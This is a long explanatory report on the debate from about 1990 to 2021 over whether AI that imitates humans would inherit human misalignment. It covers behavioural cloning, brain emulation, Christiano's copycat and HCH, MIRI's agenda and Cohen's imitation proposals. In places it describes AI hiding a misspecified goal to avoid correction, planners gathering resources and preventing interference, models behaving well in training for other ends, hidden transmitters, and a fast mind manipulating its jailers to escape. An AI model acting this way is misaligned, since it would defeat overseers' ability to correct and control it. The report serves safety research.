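# Does an AI that imitates humans inherit human misalignment? The debate before large language models

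## What was being copied, and what could go wrong

In artificial intelligence, human imitation means building a machine that behaves as a person would. From the early 1990s to about 2021, researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI debated whether such a machine would be safe. They considered both programs that learn from records of what people do and computer simulations of a particular person's brain. Both were attractive because most people, most of the time, do not try to take over the world. Critics answered that people are less trustworthy than this suggests, that a copy would inherit their vices and ambitions, that a flawed copy might be worse than the person, and that a great many copies could do damage no single person could.

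The critics foresaw that human dispositions could pass into machines, but few foresaw how this would happen in today's language models. The models picked up human traits from a vast amount of text by millions of strangers, including novels with villains, rather than from a brain scan or the imitation of one trustworthy person. Some researchers now trace language models' misbehaviour to characters, or personas, learned from that text.

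### Copying what a person does

Imitation learning trains a system to act as a demonstrator, usually a human, would in the same situation. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) also allow the demonstrator to be a program, but the safety debate was about human demonstrators. The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats as ordinary supervised learning. Engineers record situations and what the person did in each, train a predictor to guess the action from the situation, and use its guesses to control the machine. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists examples from 1964 onwards, including ALVINN, a neural network that Pomerleau trained in 1988 to drive a vehicle.

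In *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along the same flight plan, from take-off to landing. Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator logged that action along with the state of the aircraft, including its airspeed, altitude and heading, producing about 90,000 records in all. A learning program turned each pilot's log into a clone, a set of if-then rules that then flew the plane. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) includes the rule one pilot's clone used to take off, and nothing in it represents the aim of getting into the air. If the nose has risen past a certain angle, the clone holds it there; if it hasn't, and the plane is moving, the clone pulls back hard on the stick.

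The clones flew very smoothly because the learning program pruned away, as noise, most of the human pilots' twitches, lapses of attention and corrections. Bain and Sammut call this a "clean-up effect". A copy can therefore lose some random human flaws, but a bad habit that the pilot showed on every flight would stay in the rules. A clone could also fail entirely in a situation that the log did not cover, because it had no representation of what its actions were for.

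Modern systems mostly use neural networks instead of if-then rules, and they output probabilities. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, gives the quantity that behavioural cloning minimises. Slightly simplified, it is

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | s)]

Here s is a recorded situation, a is what the demonstrator did in it, π_θ(a | s) is the probability the predictor gave to that action, and E is the average over all the records. A predictor that gave the demonstrator's choice a 90% chance gets a penalty of about 0.1, while one that gave it a 1% chance gets about 4.6. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters, θ, to lower the average penalty. The formula has no term for whether the action was good. If the demonstrator cheats at cards, a predictor that gives cheating a high probability gets a lower penalty than one that gives it a low probability.

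A low penalty also doesn't guarantee that the clone will do well once it acts on its own. Its small errors add up and lead it into situations the demonstrator never encountered, so the demonstrator's record doesn't cover them. This is a case of distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system learned in and the ones it later faces.

### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would copy the brain itself. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, propose scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They called it "only a theoretical technology".

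They also give a useful definition of the difference between copying behaviour and copying the process that produces it. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives inputs I, moves to its next state by some rule f, and produces behaviour by some rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system *simulates* the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving matching inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if its internal rule is also f, give or take a relabelling of the states. (Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent emulation would drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom settle for behaviour within the range of what the person might have done.)

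The distinction matters for safety because two systems can behave identically in every situation tested and still follow different rules, in which case their past agreement is weak evidence that they will agree in a new situation. An emulation with the right f should react as the person would in new situations, including to an offer of great power. Its builders would not need to know what those reactions are. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that engineers can emulate a brain from a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which they interact, without understanding how the whole produces a mind. If they are right, engineers could copy a person's cruelty without knowing which parts of the brain produce it.

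A strong enough learner blurs the distinction between copying behaviour and copying the process that produces it. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a flexible model trained to predict human decisions should end up approximating the process by which humans reach them, including planning. Krueger thought the danger lay in the inaccuracies of that approximation, which could remain even when the model copied behaviour very well.

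### What "misaligned" meant

Many people in the debate used a definition of alignment from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose proposals for copying humans drew much of the criticism. He wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI is aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives, not competence. An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the boss prefers them to oranges is still aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a system as misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want.

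Christiano's definition does not fit copies of people well. A faithful copy of Alice tries to do what Alice would try to do, which may not be what the operator wants. To call Alice herself misaligned, we have to say with whom. Christiano acknowledged that his definition was narrower than some others, and a debate about human flaws needs a wider one, under which a person or machine is misaligned if it has dispositions that would lead it, given the chance, to seriously harm others against their wishes.

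People constantly disagree, and their disagreements do hurt people. Younger voters might cut the medical spending that older ones depend on, for example. But elections and courts limit such conflicts, as does the fact that nobody is strong enough to win outright. It is a much stronger claim that a human would do something catastrophic "given the chance", meaning with nearly unlimited power. Ordinary disagreement doesn't establish that claim, but the lack of any world dictator so far doesn't refute it either. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a machine that did so would be a poor imitation of one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who also gave the medical spending example, replied that no human has ever been *able* to, so we can't infer from this who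 would be willing.

### Inherited and introduced misalignment

An AI that imitates humans can be dangerous because the humans were dangerous or because something went wrong in the copying. In this report, a harmful disposition is "inherited" if the system has it because the humans it copied had it, and "introduced" if the humans lacked it and the copying process added it.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave an early example of the inherited kind in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was discussing machines that would amplify human minds, but his worry applies directly to copies too. He wrote that evolution has left humans with baggage that makes them "regard competition in a deadly light", even where losing is no longer deadly. A superhuman mind that grew out of a human one would start with that baggage. Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might well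 be more benign, the opposite of what later advocates of copying hoped.

Krueger gave an example of the introduced kind. A human plans over a limited period, or wants only a limited amount of anything. A learner might copy the planning but not the limit. It would then plan without any horizon, which would give it reasons the human never had to gather resources and prevent interference. (A trained model that itself plans towards a goal was later called a mesa-optimizer.) This failure would not come from any human vice. Krueger presented the idea as a conjecture. He allowed that mistakes in imitation might be relatively harmless and said he was quite uncertain how much the problem mattered.

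Participants in the debate often treated flaws inherited from humans and flaws introduced by inaccurate copying as one problem. When Cohen asked in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) whether fast, numerous imitations of people could keep the world safe from more dangerous AI, one reply pointed him to both the risks of deviating from perfect imitation and the risk that humans are themselves unsafe in extreme circumstances. These worries are fair, but they need different remedies. More accurate copying helps only with introduced flaws. Inherited flaws call for choosing a wiser person to copy, which doesn't make the copy any more accurate.

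In principle, we could tell them apart by asking whether the original person would have done the same thing in the copy's position. But nobody can run this test in the cases that matter most, because no person has ever been one of ten thousand identical colleagues thinking at a thousand times normal speed.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody in the debate wrote out the critics' case in quite this form, but most of what they said fits into it:

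1. Humans are not reliably safe.
2. A faithful copy of a human keeps the human's flaws.
3. An unfaithful copy may be worse than the human.
4. Running copies at scale enlarges whatever flaws remain.

The argument has two branches, depending on whether the copy is faithful. A faithful copy inherits the human's flaws, which is a problem only if the human had dangerous flaws to begin with, so premise 2 depends on premise 1. An unfaithful copy can be dangerous even if the human had no such flaws, so premise 3 doesn't depend on premise 1 or 2. Premise 4 needs a flaw to enlarge, but that flaw can come from either the human or the copying. Real copies will be faithful in some respects and not in others, so both branches can apply to the same machine.

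A full reply therefore has to show both that the humans being copied are safe and that the copies are accurate.

Premise 2 has decent engineering evidence behind it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a learner can repeat the errors of flawed experts, particularly in unusual cases, though the clean-up effect in the flight simulator shows that some flaws drop out. Engineers also know that clones drift away from their demonstrators' behavior. But a clone that crashes because of this drift is incompetent rather than malicious, so premise 3 needs something like Krueger's conjecture to explain why a clone that flies worse would also have a worse character.

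Premise 4 relies on the same features that made copying attractive. Cohen's two reasons for optimism were that imitations could run much faster than a human thinks and that people could make very many of them. Vinge had already described the danger of speed. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find "helpful advice" to give them that led to freedom. The number of copies matters too, because a greedy clerk who is only a nuisance alone could do far more harm as a million copies, all greedy in the same way on the same day. This is how the argument gets from ordinary human failings to a catastrophe.

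### From flight simulators to GPT-3

The engineering came first and was not about danger. Sammut and colleagues published their flight clones in 1992, and Vinge presented his essay in March 1993. By 1994 the economist Robin Hanson was writing about how copyable brains would affect an economy. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop that deliberately left ethics and social consequences for later.

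By 2016 learned imitation had become a serious subject in its own right. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano examined a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. In Christiano (2016), *How common is imitation?*, he pointed out that imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, though people rarely thought of it that way. Translation systems copied translators, and image classifiers copied the people who labelled the images. He thought such methods might stop working as they grew, but he did not expect them to become dangerous.

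His definition of alignment followed in April 2018. That December Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, turned attention to "human safety problems", Dai's phrase for the ways in which human values and judgement fail under unfamiliar conditions, great power or manipulation. Two of Dai's posts are dated 13 and 16 December on *Human-AI Safety*, an index page on the forum LessWrong. Krueger's warning and Cohen's proposal appeared in 2019, as did a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models that behave well in training as a means to other ends.

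In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of web pages and books. It was in effect a behavioural clone, with the text so far as the situation and the next fragment as the action, and training minimised the same kind of penalty as before. GPT-3 was the first general imitator of humans that the safety debate could examine, after years of relying on narrow clones and thought experiments. It differed from the copy people had been arguing about because it had learned from many people and could continue a text in almost anybody's voice.

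The year is only an approximate end. Christiano's interview and a further post by Dai, "Morality is Scary", both date from 2 December 2021, and people still make the old arguments. But the subject did change. Cohen and Hutter list six arguments that imitation learners could cause human extinction, and four date from 2019 or earlier. By their account, most of the six concern a subroutine that takes over the learner from inside, which is introduced misalignment. The one they name after "character" comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen and dates from 2022.

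## The case for copying humans

### The copycat

In his essay on Arbital, a website that hosted writing on AI safety, Christiano called the copycat more sensible than it first appears, though he concluded that it was seriously flawed. Its great attraction was that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so if you wouldn't plot to take over the world, your copycat wouldn't either.

The alternative to copying humans was to give a machine a goal. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AI asked to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might rent some computers and search through possible remedies, or it might fill the world with robotic laboratories that run experiments very fast and damage the biosphere. Both are ways of finding a cure, so the designers would have to include protecting the biosphere in the goal,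 along with everything else they cared about. If they left something out, the machine would have a reason to hide the omission, because a corrected machine would no longer pursue its present goal. A cleverer machine can make this worse because it finds more loopholes.

Nobody has to tell a copycat explicitly to protect the biosphere. The user wouldn't wreck it, so a copycat that predicts the user correctly won't either. Better prediction also brings the copycat closer to the user, so it should become safer as it becomes more capable. Cohen and Hutter rely on this in their later defence of imitation, arguing that training pushes the system towards "indistinguishability from humans", which they consider safe. This is probably the best argument for copying people, but Christiano himself stated a condition: the copycat won't scheme "unless that's what you would do in its place".

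Some early objections had workable answers. One was that it isn't obvious what a person would do "in the AI's situation" if the AI is, for example, a warehouse robot. Christiano suggested imagining that the user operates the robot by remote control. The user still pursues their own interests, but can act only through commands that the robot could issue itself. Another objection was that the user might know things that the robot's sensors miss, such as a colleague's warning about a loose shelf. In that case the robot predicts the user's behaviour as well as it can from its own sensor readings.

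People are also bad at many of the things we want machines to do. Most of us would be hopeless at folding a shirt with a remote-controlled arm, and so would a faithful copy of us. Christiano proposed copying a human who already has help from an AI. One AI handles basic motions, a person directs it through a whole task, and engineers use the recordings to train another AI that strings the motions together. Christiano thought mimicry could get beyond human level this way, because demonstrators with AI tools can do far more than people alone. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he noted that many safety researchers had ignored mimicry because it seemed limited to human level.

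*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that imitation was unlikely to stay competitive in the long run, because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Imitation might still supply "research assistants" to help with other work on alignment. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggested getting past this limit by having a model predict people it has never seen, such as the more capable people who might exist under some stated condition. The output would still be something a conceivable human could produce.

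Another complaint was that predicting a person's plan is a roundabout way of planning. Christiano replied that the predictor can use a planning algorithm to work out which plan the person would choose.

Christiano worried that a machine unable to match a person exactly might copy the person's failures instead of their successes. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposed a partial remedy, a game with three players. Hugh, a human, performs a task while imitating Arthur, the machine, as closely as he can. Arthur tries to imitate Hugh, and Eva, another AI, guesses which of them did the task. If Arthur can only crawl, for example, Hugh crawls across the room, and Arthur can then learn to cross it the same way. This doesn't work if Hugh can only walk. Arthur and Eva are scored only on the guessing game, not on any effect on the outside world, and Christiano thought this made a carefully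 engineered catastrophe much less likely.

### Approval instead of imitation

A copycat also can't act on a good idea that its user would never have had. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano described a similar agent, Arthur, that can. Arthur estimates the rating that a human, Hugh, would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

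Arthur usually predicts Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them, so Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Arthur can also predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. The ratings can cover very small steps, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Christiano thought that a system making billions of such decisions a second, each based on Hugh's predicted careful judgement, could be much smarter than Hugh.

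Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives, which is reckless given a 1% chance of death. Christiano's remedy was for Hugh to rate actions by how good or bad their results would be. Say Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for an unnecessary wait and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has slightly more than 0.999, so Arthur waits.

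Christiano thought this design would "fail gracefully". If Hugh is feeling apathetic and barely looks at the options, Arthur becomes a half-hearted worker, and people soon notice. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal would work hard at the wrong thing and try to conceal it. The designers also don't have to decide in advance how Arthur should handle unforeseen situations, and Arthur can even redesign itself if Hugh would approve.

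But Arthur searches for the action with the highest rating, which may be one that Hugh misunderstands. A copycat doesn't search this way. Christiano hoped to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that no part of it would look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings. He left open whether anybody could build an intelligent agent with no goal-directed parts, which was probably the most important question he didn't answer.

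In the LessWrong discussion *Recent AI safety work*, a reader asked how Arthur, an approval-directed agent, would differ from an upload of Hugh, the human who rates its actions. The reply was that such an agent doesn't simulate a person. Arthur only needs to make good guesses about Hugh's ratings.

### Humans consulting copies of themselves

Those guesses concern what Hugh would say after a great deal of thought, which is hard to define. In January 2016 Christiano proposed defining it as what Hugh would say if he had a machine that answered each question exactly as a copy of Hugh with the same machine would. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

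Suppose a town asks Hugh whether to build a flood wall. He doesn't know, so he asks the machine how much damage floods would do over the next fifty years without a wall, and how much a wall would cost. A different copy of Hugh gets each question. The copy working on damage asks how many floods the town had in the last fifty years and what a typical flood cost. Two more copies look these up and answer "five" and "£4 million" without consulting anyone. The copy that asked them multiplies the two numbers and reports £20 million. The copy working on the wall learns from its own two helpers that the wall would be 2 kilometres long and cost £6 million a kilometre, so it reports £12 million. Since the wall would cost less than the flood damage, Hugh tells the town to build it.

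That took seven Hughs on three levels, and none of them did anything harder than looking up a number, multiplying or comparing. Proponents hoped that a vastly larger tree could match one person thinking for a very long time. Safety researchers use the term "amplification" for combining many copies in this way to do more than one human could.

The full tree is infinite, so HCH is an ideal that nobody could build. The chain of questions must also end somewhere, because if every copy passes its question on to another, the definition doesn't determine an answer. A practical version would replace the perfect copies with a trained predictor. Hugh answers questions with help from the latest version of the predictor, and his answers become the training data for the next version.

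Christiano hoped that such a system would be as capable as the predictor inside it and still reflect Hugh's enlightened judgement, at least if Hugh was prudent and wise. He wasn't sure it would do either. He noticed that the two aims conflict, since a more guarded Hugh gets less done. Critics also doubted that well-meaning copies would form a well-meaning system.

### Why MIRI wanted robust imitation

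A 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, included "robust human imitation" as one of its eight problems. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and their co-authors asked how engineers could train a system to imitate people doing complex and difficult tasks. MIRI's announcement of the agenda, *New paper* (2016), put the problem under the heading "Increasing safety by reducing autonomy".

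Taylor and colleagues thought it impossibly difficult to write down by hand a goal that covers everything people care about. They were not much reassured by the idea of having a machine learn the goal, because the learned goal might look right but differ from ours in a way nobody had yet discovered. Their agenda also covered machines that stop and ask a human whenever their training leaves the right action unclear. Robust imitation goes further and makes the human's advice the whole objective. The machine would aim to "do what a trusted human would have done", given some time to think. They argued that if it pursued this aim correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had had the machine's abilities.

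Taylor and colleagues listed human imitation as a problem because nobody knew how to turn "do what this person would have done" into a score. A machine trying to find out what you would have done might perform brain surgery on you. They wanted a measure on which better imitation always earns a better score. In their formal version, a system receives a long record of questions x₁, x₂, … with one person's answers y₁, y₂, …, and must answer new questions as that person would. They wanted a statistical guarantee that its answers would eventually become reliably good.

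One proposal was to train a second system to tell the machine's answers from the human's, and to reward the machine for fooling it. But if the second system could judge grammar but not content, the machine would learn only to write grammatical sentences. Difficult jobs were also a problem, because a machine imitating an engineer who is inventing a new kind of jet engine might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer. Building that model could be much harder than training a machine to design the engine.

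### Yudkowsky's concession

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, attacked Christiano's larger plans at length in 2018 but granted the central claim about imitation. He wrote that an exact imitation of a person, if somebody could build one, would have exactly the same alignment properties as that person. He named Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, as people he considered reasonably aligned. He was pretty much willing to see either of them receive the keys to the universe, because he expected them to hand the keys back.

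Exact imitation excited Yudkowsky because it would avoid a difficulty he called "X-and-only-X". Suppose X is solving a Rubik's Cube. Engineers can easily test whether a program does X by running it on thousands of scrambled cubes. But a program could pass every test and also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. The engineers want a program that solves the cube and does nothing else, and no simple score measures the "nothing else". Training by score rewards every program that solves cubes, including those with a hidden transmitter. A careless team can use the easy score anyway and get ahead of a careful one. Yudkowsky thought that difficulties of this class could plausibly add two years to the careful team's work.

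Now suppose an exact imitation of Alice, an honest programmer, writes the program. Alice wouldn't hide a transmitter in her code, so the imitation wouldn't either. The code has only the properties that Alice's own code would have had, so nobody needs to test for transmitters or even think of them. Ordinary testing, by contrast, catches only the tricks that testers know how to look for.

The copy has to be exact, because one that people merely can't distinguish from Alice could still do things that people can't detect. Yudkowsky saw no way to make an exact copy without already having a superintelligence. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve X-and-only-X and that it wasn't plausible. He planned to rely partly on smarter overseers that could inspect a weaker system's reasoning.

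### Households at a computer

Cohen's 2019 proposal in *Just Imitate Humans?* was much more concrete. He suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, images, video and audio, and recording what they did at the keyboard. He wanted "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions". Their imitations would write code, make money, watch for dangerous projects, send phishing emails and manage other imitations. He was pretty sure that 7 billion imitations, about one watcher for each person alive, would be enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and he thought 1,000 might be enough.

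Wei Dai questioned him closely about the details, and he worked out a fuller version in reply. The learner starts with a huge collection of candidate programs. Each one is a complete guess at the household's policy, meaning the probability of every response to anything the people might see. Each candidate has a weight, which the learner updates by Bayes' rule whenever the humans act:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the candidate gave to what the humans did

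If two candidates have equal weight, and one gave the humans' action a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

Before each action, the learner calculates the expected information gain, which is how much it expects the next step to shift the weights it gives the candidates. If this exceeds a threshold, ε, the humans choose the action. Otherwise the learner picks one itself, using the average of the candidates' probabilities, weighted by how well each candidate has done. So in a strange situation, where the surviving candidates disagree, the humans take over.

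Cohen bounded the learner's error when it acts alone. The error is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is less than ε divided by the weight on the true candidate. If ε is 0.001 and the true candidate has half the weight, the error is below 0.002, which is tiny. But if the true candidate has only a millionth of the weight, the bound is 1,000, which is too large to be useful.

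When there are many households, the learner puts a household's number in front of each item it shows that household. Household 2's record consists of items marked "[2]", each followed by what household 2 did. To imitate household 2 later, the operator puts "[2]" in front of a new item. The learner can therefore use everyone's data without averaging their behaviour together, and the operators can choose whom to imitate.

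Dai pointed out that the imitations would work so fast that they would do far more than any human could follow, so the real people, when called in, would have no memory of most of what had happened. Cohen accepted that even a perfect imitation would therefore act like a person with amnesia between steps, who could look back at old actions and notes. He withdrew his suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook.

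Dai also doubted that imitations would arrive in time, because a safe imitation has to get people's values right, while a dangerous AI needn't know people in much detail. Cohen replied that an AI trying to take over the world would need much of the same knowledge, since it would have to understand how people think strategically and how to fool them. Neither had a way to measure how much the two kinds of AI would need to know.

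### A guarantee, with conditions

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) was a formal successor. Most theory about imitation assumed that the learner could start afresh after a mistake. The paper dropped that assumption and changed the rule for consulting the human.

Their imitator keeps a set of leading models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α admits more models and makes the imitator more cautious. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model assigns. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to a salesperson answering an email and 0.3 to ignoring it, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator answers with probability 0.6 and ignores the email with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability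 of 0.1, it asks the human to decide.

Taking the lowest figure makes the design safe. If the true model of the human is in the leading set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. Suppose the human would do something terrible with probability p, and the imitator asks for help with probability θ. The imitator does the terrible thing on its own with probability at most p, and the probability that it asks for help and the human then does the terrible thing is θp, so the total for that step is at most (1 + θ)p.

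Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of asking for help shrinks towards zero over time, and that the true model stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If α is a thousand times smaller than w, that probability is at least 99.9%. Their main theorem covers whole histories, over which the small excesses at each step can add up. An event that would have been extremely unlikely with the human acting throughout remains unlikely with the imitator.

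They tested the method on an invented travel agency with three clients, who would leave if the restaurant recommendations stopped suiting them. The imitator had to learn each client's tastes from an employee who chose by intuition, and it started with about half a million possible models of that employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Only roughly 12,000 of the steps in each run called for a recommendation, and the imitator needed help with about 4% of those.

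The proved limits are far weaker than this performance. If all the travel agency's models start with equal weight, the main theorem gives a useful limit for a disaster over those 32,768 steps only if the employee's probability of causing it has more than ten billion billion zeros after the decimal point. So the theorem shows that safe imitation of this kind is possible in principle, but not how safe any particular imitator would be.

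It also needs strong assumptions. The true model of the human must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings. Someone has to choose α well, which means estimating w without knowing which model is true. The main theorem also requires that an action has the same effect whoever chose it. This condition fails if, for example, a client would leave on learning that a machine had picked the restaurant.

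Later work gives a reason to prefer the cautious rule to the copycat's. Companies commonly train a language model to predict text, then train it further with rewards while penalising it for straying too far from the original predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this penalty can fail when the predictor is Bayesian. In unfamiliar situations, such a predictor gives some probability to actions the human would never take, and the reward training exploits them. If one of ten equally weighted models gives a disastrous action a probability of 10%, the average is at least 1%, but the lowest figure may well be zero. A LessWrong post about the paper, with the same title, gives their replacement principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which is based on the imitator that asks for help.

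### Choosing whom to copy

None of these proposals removes flaws that the copied person already has, so they all need someone trustworthy to copy. Their proponents recognized this. MIRI's agenda called for a "trusted" human, Cohen wanted "well-adjusted" ones, and Yudkowsky named specific people.

The person also has to be trustworthy in the copy's situation, which may be nothing like their own. Dai asked Cohen whether imitations that managed other imitations might develop ambitions to take over the world and shape it to their own ideals. The imitations would probably also suspect what they were, and no household would have shown how it behaves under that suspicion. Cohen considered these worries minor compared with the usual dangers of AI. With well-adjusted people, he wrote, "I don't think everyone ends up dead", however strange things became for the copies. His test was to ask whether the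 real humans would try to take over the world when the machine called them in to choose. Observing a household write code and answer email provides very little evidence about that.

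## Are humans safe enough to copy?

Critics doubted that anyone is trustworthy enough to copy, at least for policing the whole world, which was the work Cohen had in mind.

Critics who doubt that humans are safe enough to copy need to argue that ordinary, decent people have dispositions that would do enormous harm in the position a copy might occupy. It isn't enough to point out that people lie, cheat and start wars. Most liars wouldn't destroy a city if someone gave them the means, and a copy of someone who tells small lies threatens nobody.

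### Human nature as a model

When Vinge wrote his 1993 essay, he hoped to find that amplifying human minds was a clearly safer route to superhuman intelligence than building machines, but some of his own suggestions ended up seeming "a little scarey" to him. One reader of a draft warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Straight after that warning, Vinge guesses that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

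The guess covers only the human half of the comparison. Even if evolution made us dangerously competitive, a machine without our past wouldn't automatically care about us. Vinge knew this, and listed human extinction among the things superhuman machines might bring about. The best future he could ask for was one in which humans became their own successors and knowledge of our roots tempered any injustice, though he also worried about what those successors would be like.

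Philosophers who wanted to build moral machines ran into a related problem when they looked for a way to test them. In Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, an interrogator converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), considered a version in which the conversation is only about morality. The machine counts as a moral agent if interrogators can't identify it more often than chance. Since what a machine says about morality may not match how it acts, they also considered showing the interrogator descriptions of what a human and a machine had actually done. But a machine that always behaved better than people would be easy to spot, so it would fail. They therefore suggested asking the interrogator whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine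 passes if it isn't judged the less moral.

*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) reports that Allen and his co-authors accepted that machines may have to meet stricter moral standards than the ones we apply to ourselves. The essay adds that it is "far from clear" why we would want autonomous machines to be like us at all.

Imitation learning uses nearly the same test that Allen and colleagues rejected, because it penalises a clone for any departure from the demonstrator, even towards greater honesty.

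*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* later reported a version of the comparative test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In the study, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing that some came from people and others from GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When then asked which evaluations were the computer's, they identified them more often than chance. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, arguably because its evaluations were too good. The result shows that a system trained on human text can produce better moral commentary than a typical person. It doesn't show how the system would act, since someone can write well about honesty and still be dishonest.

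The philosopher Eric Dietrich went much further than Vinge in *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2011). He thought that moral growth is mostly a matter of learning that other beings are as real as you are and that their pain and hopes matter too. He called this the "Copernican turn", because you discover that you aren't the centre of the universe. A child who enjoys pulling the wings off flies grows up and sees that it's cruel. Whole societies can make similar progress, though they took thousands of years to reject slavery.

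But Dietrich believed that humans will never finish the turn. Evolution gave us strong preferences for our relatives, for our own group and for mating, and he blamed these for much child abuse, racism and rape. He thought, for example, that we are inclined to dislike outsiders because groups whose members cooperated and fought outsiders did well, though historical accident determines which outsiders we dislike. Some of his evolutionary explanations are very controversial, particularly the one about rape. He was also explaining ordinary wickedness, and deliberately set aside people like Hitler and Pol Pot, whom he thought science could not explain well. A person could have all these ordinary vices without being close to wanting to rule the world.

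Dietrich's solution was to build machines with our intelligence and sympathy but without our evolutionary past. He thought they would complete the Copernican turn instantly and know that slavery was wrong as soon as they considered it. He inferred that they wouldn't kill us. He also argued that humans, by then morally inferior and no longer needed, should bring about their own extinction.

Dietrich's argument offers the least support for the step that matters most to safety researchers. He admitted that intelligence doesn't produce concern for others, since there are many intelligent evil people. He then supposed that a machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious, and that a conscious machine would feel sympathy once it grasped that others matter. But a torturer may understand perfectly well that his victim is in pain and feel no sympathy. Even if the machines were morally better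 than us, that would be only mildly comforting if they agreed with Dietrich about what should happen to us.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, discusses a more careful version of the thought that evolution has spoiled our values. On this version, natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. If people favour their own group because the habit helped their ancestors to reproduce, the fact that it feels right is poor evidence that it is right. The paper argues that anyone trying to align AI has to deal with such arguments, and that the alignment literature had ignored them. They are a problem for copying humans, because a copy would have the same feelings and find them just as convincing. But they don't show which values are defective or how dangerous those values are. Evolution also produced parental love, and its origin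 is no reason to want a machine without anything like it.

### Dai's human safety problems

Vinge and Dietrich were worried about bad motives. Wei Dai's human safety problems can arise in people whose motives are fine.

A machine-learning system can behave absurdly when its inputs differ from its training data, a problem called distributional shift. It can even fail on adversarial examples, which look normal but have been altered slightly to fool it. For instance, tiny changes to a photograph of a panda can make an image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs label it a gibbon. In December 2018, Dai pointed out that human values also came from a limited range of situations, and saw no reason to expect them to be free of the same weaknesses.

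An AI that sincerely tries to help could expose these weaknesses by accident. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or put them in situations where their values give essentially random answers. Dai gave the example of someone who discovers that creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved in a game on their very powerful computer. May they switch it off? What if they save the game first but never plan to resume it? What if an identical copy is running on the same machine? Most people have no settled reaction to these questions, so even a kind person could easily do something dreadful. Leaving every such game running isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

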